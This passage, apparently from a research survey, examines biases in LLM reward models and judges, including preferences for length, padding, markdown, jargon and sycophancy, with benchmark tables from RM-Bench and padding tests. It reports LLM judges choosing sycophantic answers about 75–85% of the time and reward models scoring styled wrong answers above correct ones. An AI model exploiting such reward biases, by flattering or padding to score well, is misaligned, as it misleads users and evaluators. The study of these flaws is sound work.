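The strongest preference, for structure, was also the least miscalibrated. By a 50% standard, it would count as a severe bias, but people chose the structured version just as often as the model did. The low miscalibration is only weak evidence of good judgment, because when people and the model both choose the structured version nine times in ten, they will mostly agree even if the model can't tell which answers suit a list.

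Jargon shows the opposite pattern. A skew of 47.5% would be very close to ideal under the 50% test, yet people chose the jargon version in only about one pair in five. The models predicted people's choices no better than an unrelated process with the same skew. The rate at which people chose jargon also depends on who judged. GPT-4o had instructions to write the jargon version for "a technically proficient audience", but the judges were crowd workers reading answers to everyday questions.

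The researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to pick the better answer directly, and these models had different weaknesses from the reward models. They chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people, and differed most from human judgement on length and vagueness. All four reward models were trained on the same 2024 preference dataset, Skywork, so their shared errors may reflect that dataset more than reward models in general.

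### How firm the human baseline is

The human votes were less consistent than a single majority label suggests. The paper reports an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, after dropping ties and three-way splits. Random votes would give a rate of 75%. The rate was 85.7% for vagueness, 80.7% for structure and 77.3% for jargon, but only 74.1% for sycophancy and 71.9% for length. For those two features, the majority vote on any single pair is close to random, and even an excellent reward model would have shown considerable miscalibration.

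The skew comparison is more reliable because it averages over pairs. People preferred the longer version in 33.7% of 89 usable pairs, too far below half to plausibly be chance. By contrast, in one set of ordinary votes from Chatbot Arena that Zhang and colleagues analysed, preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. People thus tend to choose longer answers when the answers also offer something besides length, but shorter ones when a rewriter has mostly added words.

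The pairs are also flawed, because the two answers can differ in more than the trait being tested. In the paper's example of vagueness, the vague answer is a set of labelled points such as "Data Utilization" and "Diverse Applications", while the specific answer is continuous prose. The reward model chose the vague answer, but the labels may have contributed, since these models strongly favour structure.

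People can also agree on the wrong answer. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors sometimes got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. A reward model that copied these judgements would have zero miscalibration but would still sometimes favour answers with factual errors.

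Two methods from September 2026 use human votes more cautiously. He and colleagues treat a feature as a potential bias only if the reward model's scores contradict a clear human preference and adding or removing the feature also moves the score in the expected direction. Their method therefore doesn't flag structure where people want it. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds a test called Arena-StyleConflict from real votes, without rewriting any answers. It keeps pairs in which the voter chose the shorter answer and the other was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much markdown. A reward model fails on a pair when it scores the longer answer higher, against the voter's judgement. However, a model that always scored the shorter answer higher would get 100%, so the test can't detect overcorrection.

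### Where the models' preferences may come from

Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the difference in each feature between two answers, such as the difference in length, with which answer models and people chose. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. Models were therefore moderately more likely to choose an answer with more of a feature, while people were slightly less likely to. The paper describes the features as nearly three times as predictive of model choices as of human ones, but the difference in sign matters more than the ratio.

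They then looked for the source in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork training data. Annotators had chosen the structured answer in 65.5% of pairs where only one answer was structured, and the answer with jargon in 54.4% of pairs where only one used jargon. A reward model whose only input was whether an answer was structured would learn to add 0.64 points for structure. The equivalent model for jargon would learn to add 0.18.

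For structure, the training data and the controlled pairs agree. For jargon, they conflict. Answers with jargon won slightly more than half the time in training but only 20.9% of the time when people saw jargon added to an otherwise similar answer. A model that learned a small bonus for jargon would be matching a real pattern in its data but rewarding the wrong cause. The paper suggests that judges notice a feature more when a rewrite isolates it. Another possibility is that jargon in ordinary answers often accompanies expertise, which people do value. The correlations don't show which explanation is right or prove that the imbalance caused the models' preferences, although retraining on counterfactual pairs did lower average miscalibration to 32.5%.

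### A definition of a spurious feature

Lamparth and colleagues define the idea behind all these tests more exactly. Take a list of measurable features φ₁ to φ_K, such as length, confidence and sycophancy, and a collection of prompts and answers on which to evaluate a reward model, which they call the audit distribution. Feature φᵢ is spurious if

E[R | x, all features] = E[R | x, all features except φᵢ]

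where R is the true reward and x is the prompt. In words, once the prompt and the other features are known, learning the value of φᵢ doesn't change the expected quality of the answer. If it does, the feature is "structurally relevant".

Whether a feature counts as relevant or spurious depends on which other features are listed. Suppose an answer gets a reward of 1 if it covers everything the user asked and 0 otherwise, and that 70% of long answers and 40% of short ones cover everything. If length is the only feature listed, it is relevant, because the expected reward is 0.7 for long answers and 0.4 for short ones. If coverage is also listed, length is spurious, because coverage alone determines the reward.

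The definition also needs answers that differ in one feature and match in all the others. If length and coverage always rose and fell together, either could be worked out from the other, and both would trivially count as spurious. Features of real text are often almost this closely linked. For example, a very short answer has little room for exclamation marks, so length and the number of exclamation marks can't vary freely.

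Length is hard to classify even with a good list. Lamparth and colleagues argue that it contributes something directly, by making answers more comprehensive, but is also tied to hedging and sycophancy. Their definition has no category for partly useful features, so it generally classes length as relevant. They call this conservative because their count of bias substitutions then leaves out shifts towards such features.

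### Why preference data cannot settle the matter

The definition refers to true reward, but preference data record only people's choices. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out conditions under which those choices would reveal what causes a preference. Two of these conditions are that no hidden factor influences both which answers people see and what they prefer, and that every combination of relevant features has some chance of appearing.

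Ordinary data collection can violate the requirement about hidden influences because users write their own prompts. In the paper's example, medical experts ask specialised questions and like the jargon-filled answers they receive. Other users ask simpler questions and would not like jargon. When both groups' votes are pooled, jargon looks better than most readers would find it.

Correlated features cause the other problem. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar defined a reward that was one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, used it to label pairs from a public dataset, and varied how strongly the two qualities were correlated in training. At a correlation of 0.6, close to the 0.63 in the full dataset, the reward model ranked 67.8% of new pairs correctly when the correlation held and 59.7% when it was reversed. With no correlation in training, accuracy on the reversed pairs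 was 64.5%. More data can help if some answers have one quality without the other, but if the correlation is perfect, no amount of data would let the model separate them.

Ordinary accuracy tests miss this kind of mistake because the test pairs usually contain the same correlations as the training pairs. In three benchmark tasks, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) found that rewards learned from large amounts of preference data had high test accuracy but led to poor policies.

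Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting data in which researchers deliberately control the features. Counterfactual pairs with human votes go some way towards this, since they can separate jargon from expertise far better than ordinary votes can. But they don't settle whose judgement defines quality. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated the same answers with the same scoring guide and agreed poorly. Interviews showed that the differences came from incompatible clinical frameworks rather than carelessness, so collecting more votes would not have resolved them. In practice, the developer often decides. Lamparth and colleagues note that anyone who sets out to remove a feature's influence on the reward has already declared that feature spurious.

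## Longer answers and padding

The "length" of an answer can mean how many words it has, how much information it contains, or how often it repeats itself. Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg, and the answer is "Seven minutes for a soft yolk."

| Longer version | What the extra words do |
|---|---|
| "If you would like the yolk to stay soft, boil the egg for about seven minutes." | Say the same thing less briefly |
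| "Seven minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a firm one." | Add information |
| "Seven minutes for a soft yolk. So boil it for seven minutes." | Repeat the answer |

All three are longer than the original, but only the one with two cooking times gives the user new information. Padding usually refers to the other two cases, which add words but no information.

Many studies of length bias measure only word count. Hu and colleagues (2025), cited by Fein and colleagues, explain the bias through two components: how desirable an answer is and how densely it packs information. On that view, a preference for long answers is more than a spurious correlation with word count, so a test has to control what the extra words contain.

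### Length in preference data

Early evidence of length bias came from the training data. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, counted how often the longer answer was preferred in three open datasets. They then trained a reward model on each dataset, scored groups of eight answers to the same prompt, and calculated the correlation between score and length within each group.

| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Longer answer preferred | Reward model's accuracy | Score–length correlation |
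|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human annotators | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | Upvotes on a technical forum | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | A language model prompted to write better and worse answers | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

The data favor longer answers only modestly. In WebGPT, the longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of comparisons, so a reward model that learned only this imbalance would add ln(0.557/0.443), or 0.23 points, to the longer answer. WebGPT has the smallest imbalance of the datasets but the highest correlation between length and score, at 0.72. Squaring that gives 0.52, so length accounted for roughly half the variation in scores between answers to the same prompt.

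How strongly length correlates with a reward model's scores depends on what else affects them. If the model has learned little about quality, even a small bonus for length can dominate the scores. This fits the WebGPT model, whose accuracy was only 6 points better than always picking the longer answer. Singhal and colleagues also tracked how confidently each model ranked its training pairs over several rounds of training. For most pairs, confidence stayed close to zero, meaning the model had hardly learned to tell the two answers apart. When a model was confident, it mostly scored the longer answer higher, and most of its confident mistakes were on pairs where the shorter answer was preferred.

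They then removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. The WebGPT model's correlation with length fell to −0.13, but its accuracy also fell, to 52.6%, barely better than chance. Some of that loss may come from having less training data. On Stack, the correlation fell to −0.09 and accuracy stayed at 61.9%, so that model had learned something besides length. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Balancing the data this way therefore doesn't guarantee a reward model that ignores length.

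Reward models built on newer base models showed the same pattern when trained on ordinary preference data. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, split a test set by which answer was longer. Their reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B ranked 80.7% of pairs correctly when the chosen answer was longer and 56.9% when it was shorter. One based on Gemma2-9B ranked 80.9% correctly when the chosen answer was longer and 47.6%, slightly worse than chance, when it was shorter. This weakness is hard to see in its overall accuracy of 66.4%, partly because the chosen answer was longer in 58% of the test pairs.

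### A padding test on maths problems

The datasets above leave open whether a longer answer won because of its length or its content. Maths problems make the two easier to separate, because a solution can grow to several times its length and still reach the same answer. Fein and colleagues used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, to test five public reward models:

- **DeBERTa**, a 2023 model from the OpenAssistant project and the oldest of the five
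- **Skywork-Llama-8B**, **Skywork-Qwen-8B** and **Skywork-Qwen-0.6B**, three models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, which share a training procedure but start from different language models
- **AllenAI-Llama-8B**, a model from the Allen Institute for AI

The four newer models were close to the state of the art when the paper appeared, and Skywork-Llama-8B led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, which ranks reward models by accuracy.

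For each problem, the researchers had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 100 solutions and sampled one correct and one incorrect solution. The correct ones averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same language model then rewrote the correct solution to be at least two to three times as long, adding explanation, detail at each step and context but keeping the same final answer. The padded solutions averaged 477 words.

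Each reward model compared the incorrect solution with the concise correct one and with the padded correct one. If length has no effect, the model's accuracy should be the same in both comparisons.

| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct answer | Accuracy, padded correct answer | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
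| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were about equally long. Its 83.7% score almost certainly reflects a preference for longer text rather than good judgement. Padding the incorrect solutions would presumably have raised their scores just as much, though the test does not include that comparison.

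The newer models have the opposite problem. AllenAI-Llama-8B ranked about four in five pairs correctly, but did little better than chance when the correct solution was made longer. In at least a quarter of the problems, padding the correct solution made the model prefer a wrong one.

It is reasonable for a reward model to score padded answers somewhat lower, since most people in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues disliked padding too. Fein and colleagues therefore accept that length may affect scores in some cases, but hold that wordiness alone should not make a model score an incorrect answer above a correct one. All four newer models fail this standard on some problems.

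The test doesn't isolate word count, because the rewriting instructions were to add explanation and context, not repetition. The added text may also contain mistakes, since an 8-billion-parameter model wrote it, and a reward model would be right to lower the score for any it detected. Such mistakes could account for some of the drop in accuracy, but they are less likely to explain all 25 points, because the same padded solutions lowered Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy by only 7.5 points.

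### How a correction can go too far

Fein and colleagues attribute the newer models' bias against longer answers to overcorrection by developers, who knew about length bias and curated the training data to remove it. They also cite a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues, who observed that existing methods for removing length bias often overcorrect.

Balancing a dataset can make a reward model penalise length even if the developer never intends it. Suppose that longer answers usually contain an extra useful detail, that the detail is worth 0.4 points to annotators, and that longer answers therefore win 60% of the time. The developer drops pairs until longer answers win only 50%, but most of them still contain the extra detail. If the model learns from other pairs, with answers of equal length, that such a detail is worth 0.4 points, it can fit the balanced data only by subtracting about 0.4 points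 for length. A long answer with the detail then gains nothing overall, while a padded answer, which is long but lacks the detail, loses about 0.4 points.

Overcorrection could arise as in this example, but the experiment doesn't establish that it did. DeBERTa differs from the newer models in size, design and age as well as training data, so we can't tell from comparing them which difference matters. The three Skywork models shared a training procedure, yet their accuracy drops ranged from 7.5 to 13.9 points, which suggests that the starting language model also affects the result. A more direct check would be to train the same model on curated and uncurated data and give both versions the padding test.

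The direction of the bias may also depend on the prompt. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested models trained on an older Skywork dataset and found that they tended to favour longer answers to everyday questions. The later Skywork models, however, penalised longer solutions to maths problems. Either the newer training data or the change from everyday questions to maths could explain the difference.

### The same content at two lengths

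Another way to hold the content constant is to write the same answer at two lengths. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, made three versions of each chosen answer. They lengthened it without changing its meaning, shortened the lengthened version, and wrote another long version that was allowed to drift slightly off topic. Comparing two rewrites follows the approach of RATE, described earlier, which found much smaller effects of length than naive comparisons had.

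One of the prompts asks why the Kardashians are so famous. The lengthened answer has about 165 words and the shortened one about 110, but they make nearly the same points in the same order. The family "has undeniably emerged as a prominent and influential cultural phenomenon" in one and "has become a significant cultural phenomenon" in the other. The off-topic version adds information that the user didn't ask for, about how social media blurs public and private life.

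The researchers tested an ordinary reward model and one that they had trained to pay more attention to what the prompt asks for, each in a 2-billion and a 9-billion-parameter version. These are the results on prompts about general helpfulness:

| Reward model | "Accuracy", longer vs shorter | Accuracy, on-topic vs off-topic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 2B | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Modified, 2B | 48.2% | 56.4% |
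| Ordinary, 9B | 24.6% | 50.0% |
| Modified, 9B | 48.0% | 64.2% |

The middle column is hard to interpret because the paper never defines which of the two versions counts as correct. The ordinary 9B model preferred one length about three times as often as the other, but the figure does not show which. The modified models chose each length about half the time, so they had little overall preference under either definition.

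In the other comparison, the off-topic answers were longer still, so a model that penalized length should have rejected them easily. Instead, the ordinary 2B model preferred them about 60% of the time and the 9B model half the time. This fits a preference for longer text better than an aversion to it, although something else about the digressions may also have raised their scores. The evaluation set had 100 helpfulness prompts, so each figure has a sampling error of around 5 points. The gap between 24.6% and 48.0% is too wide to be noise, but the improvement from 50.0% to 64.2% is less certain.

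### Correlations across prompts and within one prompt

Instead of rewriting answers, many papers report how strongly reward correlates with length in existing ones. They can calculate this correlation in two ways. A pooled correlation puts the answers to all prompts together. A within-prompt correlation compares only answers to the same prompt and then averages the results over prompts. The two can even have opposite signs, as in this invented example:

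| Prompt | Answer lengths (words) | Scores | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | 10, 20, 30 | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 | −1 |
| How does photosynthesis work? | 200, 300, 400 | 3.2, 3.1, 3.0 | −1 |
| Both together | | | +0.90 |

The reward model gives the shortest answer to each question the highest score. The pooled correlation between length and score is strongly positive only because the answers to the photosynthesis question are longer and score higher than the others.

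Best-of-n sampling compares only answers to the same prompt, so it never compares an answer about France with one about photosynthesis. In this example it would return the shortest answer to each prompt, even though the pooled correlation between length and reward is positive. Reinforcement learning is similar. Lamparth and colleagues point out that the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores doesn't affect the optimal policy, but can change how strongly the reward appears to depend on a feature across the whole dataset. Part of a pooled correlation may therefore come from these constants, which affect neither the ranking of answers to a prompt nor the optimal policy.

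Fein and colleagues measured both kinds of correlation for their five reward models. The pooled figures below are for RewardBench 2. The within-prompt figures are for the general instructions in AlpacaEval and for GSM8K, using 64 answers to each prompt, all written by a small language model.

| Reward model | Pooled, RewardBench 2 | Within prompt, AlpacaEval | Within prompt, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
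| DeBERTa | 0.611 | 0.168 | 0.297 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.369 | −0.061 | 0.030 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.022 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.296 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.465 | 0.088 | −0.024 |

The pooled figures are rank correlations on a different dataset, so they are not strictly comparable with the others. But the gap also appears within the same set of AlpacaEval answers, where the average absolute correlation was 0.316 when pooled and 0.10 within prompts.

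AllenAI-Llama-8B penalized padding more than any other model in the GSM8K test, even though its pooled correlation of 0.369 suggests that it overrates long answers. A developer who relied on the pooled figure might reduce the reward for length further and make that penalty worse.

Fein and colleagues applied a calibration method published by Huang and colleagues, which estimates the relation between reward and length across a dataset and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, the method cut the average pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average within-prompt correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and was negative for four of the five models. On GSM8K, the method moved the within-prompt correlations of the four newer models from near zero to between 0.07 and 0.15. The share of problems for which best-of-64 selected a correct solution fell from 62.1% to 61.2% on average, and from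 71.5% to 67.9% for AllenAI-Llama-8B.

Within-prompt correlations are more relevant to selection, but they don't isolate the effect of length either. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), which studies a model that scores answers during training, reports that long responses in its data were correct less often. A scorer that recognised correct answers would therefore tend to give long ones lower scores, so the paper counts as bias only the trend that remains after accounting for this. If long GSM8K solutions are also wrong more often, a scorer could slightly favour length and still show a correlation of zero.

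A correlation near zero is also weak evidence about lengths that are rare in the sample. Skywork-Qwen-8B had a within-prompt correlation of −0.005 on GSM8K, but its accuracy still fell by 14 points when the correct solutions grew to almost three times their length. During training, a policy's answers can move just as far from the lengths its developers measured.

### Where the effect of length levels off

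A single correlation also describes the relation between reward and length as a straight line. Zhao and colleagues trained a small network to predict a reward model's scores from answer length alone, so the relation could take any shape. The predicted reward rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens (roughly 75 English words), then flattened and in some cases fell slightly.

This curve pools answers to different prompts, so it has the weakness described above. The early rise may also be partly justified, since a 20-token answer often leaves out something useful. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often favour detailed answers and that the ideal correlation between reward and length may not be zero.

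If the length bonus does level off, that could also explain overcorrection. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 points per token up to 100 tokens and nothing after that. A developer who looks mainly at short answers might subtract 0.01 points per token from every score. This cancels the 1-point bonus for a 100-token answer. A 500-token answer gets the same bonus but loses 5 points, so it ends up scoring 4 points lower than an equally good short answer.

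## Lists, headers and bold text

Language models often format their answers in markdown, which uses asterisks for bold text, hash signs for headers, and dashes or numbers for lists. Answers with more formatting also tend to be longer. In the Chatbot Arena votes described earlier, most of the apparent preference for lists disappeared once the analysis accounted for length. Formatting should still be easier to isolate than length, because removing the asterisks from a bold word doesn't change the word.

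### Removing one feature at a time

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang and colleagues compared answers with copies that lacked one feature. They used 200 pairs per feature, with answers from seven open language models to Chatbot Arena prompts. The table shows how often each evaluator preferred the version with the feature, counting a tie as half.

| Evaluator | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
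| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted as a judge | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% | 87.25% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% | 75% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 97% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 84.75% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 62% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 27% |

With 200 pairs, a figure near 50% has a sampling error of about 3.5 points, so most of these preferences are far too strong to be chance. Six of the seven evaluators favoured bold text, but they agreed on little else. A single "formatting bias" score would hide these differences. ArmoRM almost always chose the bold version but showed no preference on lists. FsfairX rejected emojis 85% of the time, while Skywork-Critic nearly always chose them. The seventh evaluator, the chat model Zephyr, chose bold text in only 37.5% of pairs. The paper gives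 Zephyr's figure for lists as 50% in one place and 82% in another.

OffsetBias is NCSOFT's corrected version of FsfairX, but the corrections did not target formatting. The preference for bold text weakened, while the preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

Removing a feature can also make an answer worse. A link may be the source that the user asked for, and the human votes discussed earlier showed that people like structure in many answers. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4 and human voters both favored bold text and lists, but only GPT-4 favored emojis and links. They inferred this from how often each feature appeared in preferred and rejected answers, and did not show people the edited pairs.

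Formatting can also change which of two different answers a model prefers. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts when the sun is 22° above the horizon. Both answers reach the correct 148.51 metres, and GPT-4 preferred the second, which presented the mathematics more formally. After the researchers bolded parts of the first answer, GPT-4 preferred that one. They selected this example to illustrate the effect, and GPT-4 chose a correct answer both times.

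### Formatting against correctness

The three answers about Schrödinger's cat come from RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether style can outweigh an error. Liu and colleagues built it from 1,327 prompts, each with a correct and an incorrect answer.

| Domain | Prompts | Incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | GPT-4o's correct answer with a factual error inserted |
| Maths | 529 | A GPT-4o solution with the wrong result |
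| Code | 228 | A GPT-4o program that fails its tests |
| Safety | 441 | A needless refusal of a harmless question, or a harmful answer to a dangerous one |

Earlier benchmarks often took the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could score well by recognising the strong model's style. In RM-Bench, GPT-4o wrote both answers for every prompt except the 284 dangerous requests. For those, GPT-4o wrote the refusal and an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answer.

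GPT-4o's answers were usually detailed and formatted in markdown. The researchers had it remove the markdown to make a detailed plain-text version, and then summarise that to make a concise version. Three versions of the correct answer and three of the incorrect one give nine pairings:

| | Incorrect: concise | Incorrect: detailed, plain | Incorrect: detailed, markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
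| **Correct: detailed, plain** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct: detailed, markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Easy accuracy is the average over the three pairings in which the correct answer has the more elaborate style. The styles match in the normal pairings, and the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style in the hard ones. Each of the three figures is an equally weighted average of the four domains, and random guessing would give 50% on each.

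Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024. The one with the highest average, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on easy pairs, 74.7% on normal pairs and 46.6% on hard pairs, where random guessing would score 50%. Liu and colleagues call 46.6% an average performance in the abstract, but the average over all nine pairings was 70.1%. Thirteen of the 20 best models scored below 50% on hard pairs.

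One model in the top 20 showed the opposite pattern. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a chat model that the researchers used as a reward model, scored 57.5% on easy pairs, where the correct answer was the more elaborate one, and 69.4% on hard pairs, the highest hard accuracy of the 20. High hard accuracy can therefore come from a bias against elaborate answers, so it needs to be read alongside easy accuracy.

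### Separating substance from style

A low hard accuracy has two possible causes. The reward model may give a large bonus for style, or it may barely notice the error, so that even a small bonus decides the outcome. A simple model helps to tell these apart. Suppose that the correct answer's lead over the incorrect one is the sum of three parts:

- a substance margin m, for being correct
- a style bonus b, which is added in easy pairs, subtracted in hard pairs and absent in normal ones
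- random noise that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1

The reward model ranks a pair correctly when the total is above zero. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, then

easy = Φ(m + b), normal = Φ(m), hard = Φ(m − b)

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on a 2024 preference dataset. It scored 87.6% on easy pairs, 70.6% on normal pairs and 42.4% on hard ones. Reading the formula backwards:

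1. Φ(m) = 0.706 gives m ≈ 0.54.
2. Φ(m + b) = 0.876 gives m + b ≈ 1.16, so b ≈ 0.61.
3. Φ(m − b) = 0.424 gives m − b ≈ −0.19, so b ≈ 0.73.

An elaborate style thus raised an answer's score from this reward model by about 0.6 to 0.7 noise units, while being correct raised it by about 0.54. Hard accuracy falls below 50% whenever style raises the score more than correctness does.

This model is a simplification, and if it were exact, the two estimates of b would be equal. It treats the step from concise to plain text as equal to the step from plain text to markdown, and the jump from concise to markdown as no larger than either. It also fits one margin to four domains that differ greatly in difficulty. In 2024 the leading reward model averaged 95.7% on safety but 54.5% on code. The results are useful for rough comparisons but shouldn't be taken as measurements of anything inside the reward model.

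### Scores since 2024

The largest improvement came in July 2025 from Liu, Zeng and colleagues, in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 26 million preference pairs, selected using both human annotators and language models. An experimental version also used pairs from the discarded data with their labels reversed. The table shows the results of the calculation above for some of these models and for others, using the average of the two estimates of the style bonus.

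| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Substance margin | Style bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 2024 data (2026) | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, HelpSteer3 data (2026) | 93.1% | 73.9% | 34.8% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 93.0% | 83.4% | 59.7% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
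| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| The same, experimental version | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 1.9 | 0.2 |

The best of these models now rank more than 90% of hard pairs correctly, so the 2024 results are no longer state of the art. *Patterning in Practice* (September 2026) still describes the V2 series as state of the art in robustness to length and formatting on this benchmark, and *Open Rubric System* (2026) uses the scores of the V2 series' 8-billion-parameter Llama model for comparison.

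Much of the progress came from better error detection. The 1.7-billion-parameter V2 model has about the same style bonus as the 2024 model, but its larger substance margin makes its hard accuracy 13 points higher. Only the bigger V2 models also have a clearly smaller style bonus.

Not every new reward model shows these gains. The Qwen3-8B model trained on HelpSteer3 is one of nine reward models that Miao, Liang and Du (2026) trained in *AdaJudge* on about 40,500 pairs labelled by people. All nine scored between 21.1% and 43.7% on hard pairs and between 79% and 94% on easy ones. The V2 model built on Qwen3-8B has less than half the style bonus of the HelpSteer3 model and a much larger substance margin. Training data is the obvious explanation, although the two teams also used different training methods.

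The *AdaJudge* results also show why average accuracy is a poor guide to style bias. The method changes how a reward model combines its internal states into a score. It raised the average accuracy of Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model, from 58.0% to 59.8%. Easy accuracy rose by 13 points, but hard accuracy fell from 34.7% to 21.1%. A ranking by average accuracy would favor the new version, even though its style bonus grew from about 0.6 to 1.1 noise units by the calculation above.

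Scores from different papers may not be comparable. *BiasReducer* reports a hard accuracy of 58.3% for InternLM2-7B and 44.6% for RM-Mistral-7B before any correction. The 2024 paper reports 45.1% and 34.9% for the same two models. Different domain weightings might explain part of the gap.

A good score on RM-Bench also doesn't guarantee good performance on other data. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B had a hard accuracy of about 60% on RM-Bench, but on Arena-StyleConflict, the set of real votes in which people chose the shorter answer, it agreed with the voter only 22.9% of the time. Both answers in an Arena pair may be acceptable, in which case they differ less in substance and the style bonus can more easily change which one scores higher. The votes are also noisier than RM-Bench's labels, so even an ideal reward model would disagree with some of them.

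### What else changes between the versions

RM-Bench's three styles differ in more than formatting. The table gives the average length of the correct answers, in tokens.

| Domain | Concise | Detailed, plain | Detailed, markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 40 | 351 | 423 |
| Safety | 25 | 172 | 385 |
| Maths | 319 | 500 | 720 |
| Code | 503 | 628 | 664 |

Every step towards a more elaborate style also makes the answer longer, so hard accuracy measures the combined effect of length and markdown. In the safety domain, removing the markdown cut the average answer length by more than half, which is too much to be only asterisks and hash signs. GPT-4o was instructed not to change the content, but evidently it sometimes did. For example, the markdown answer about Schrödinger's cat describes the radioactive atom, the Geiger counter and the poison, but the plain-text version mentions none of them.

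The concise versions are summaries, so they omit information. In a hard pair in the chat domain, the correct answer may be 40 tokens long and the incorrect one more than 400. If the long answer explains the topic well but contains one wrong detail, a reader might reasonably find it more useful, so some of the reward models' "errors" on these pairs are debatable.

This objection is much weaker for maths and code. A program that fails its tests is worse than one that passes them, however well it is explained, and the concise programs are still three quarters as long as the markdown versions. The leading model of 2024 also did worst on hard pairs in these two domains, scoring 28.4% in maths and 30.7% in code. Missing content can't be the main reason for those failures. A small substance margin probably contributed, since the model's average accuracy on code across all nine pairings was barely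 better than chance.

Rewriting an answer can also change how wrong it is. One coding task asks for a function that rounds halves away from zero, and the incorrect program uses Python's built-in rounding, which does not do this. The concise version contains only that error. The detailed versions also claim that Python's rounding meets the requirement, which gives the reward model a second error to detect. Answer lengths don't match exactly even in the normal pairs. In the chat domain, the detailed incorrect answers are about 16% longer than the correct ones, so a reward model that scores longer answers higher loses some accuracy there too.

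Most papers report only the averages, but reporting the nine pairings separately would help show the effect of formatting. The pairing of a correct plain-text program with an incorrect markdown one comes close to isolating that effect, because the two differ in length by only about 5%. *SteerRM* (2026) instead uses pairs of markdown and plain-text answers with the same content to find which internal features of a reward model respond to formatting.

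The Skywork-Reward-V2 models gave longer solutions lower scores in the padding test on maths problems. But on RM-Bench, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model does better when the correct answer is the longer, more formatted one (97.0% against 86.5%). Markdown may raise its scores more than length lowers them, or the longer answers in RM-Bench may contain useful content that the padded solutions lacked. The averages are consistent with both explanations.

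Liu and colleagues offer some evidence that RM-Bench is still useful. For four reward models trained on different preference datasets, they compared RM-Bench scores with how well policies trained using those models performed on maths, code and safety tasks. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for the older benchmark RewardBench. With only four reward models, neither figure is precise.

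### How little data creates the preference

Zhang and colleagues also tested how a reward model acquires a preference for formatting. A model trained on 71,600 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4, preferred bold text 89% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. The researchers then removed every pair in which an answer contained the feature under study and retrained the model. The preference for lists fell to 51%, and that for bold text fell to 57.5%, slightly more than chance would explain.

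They added a small number of pairs to this filtered dataset. In each pair, the chosen answer had the feature and the rejected answer was the same text without it.

| Added pairs | Prefers bold | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
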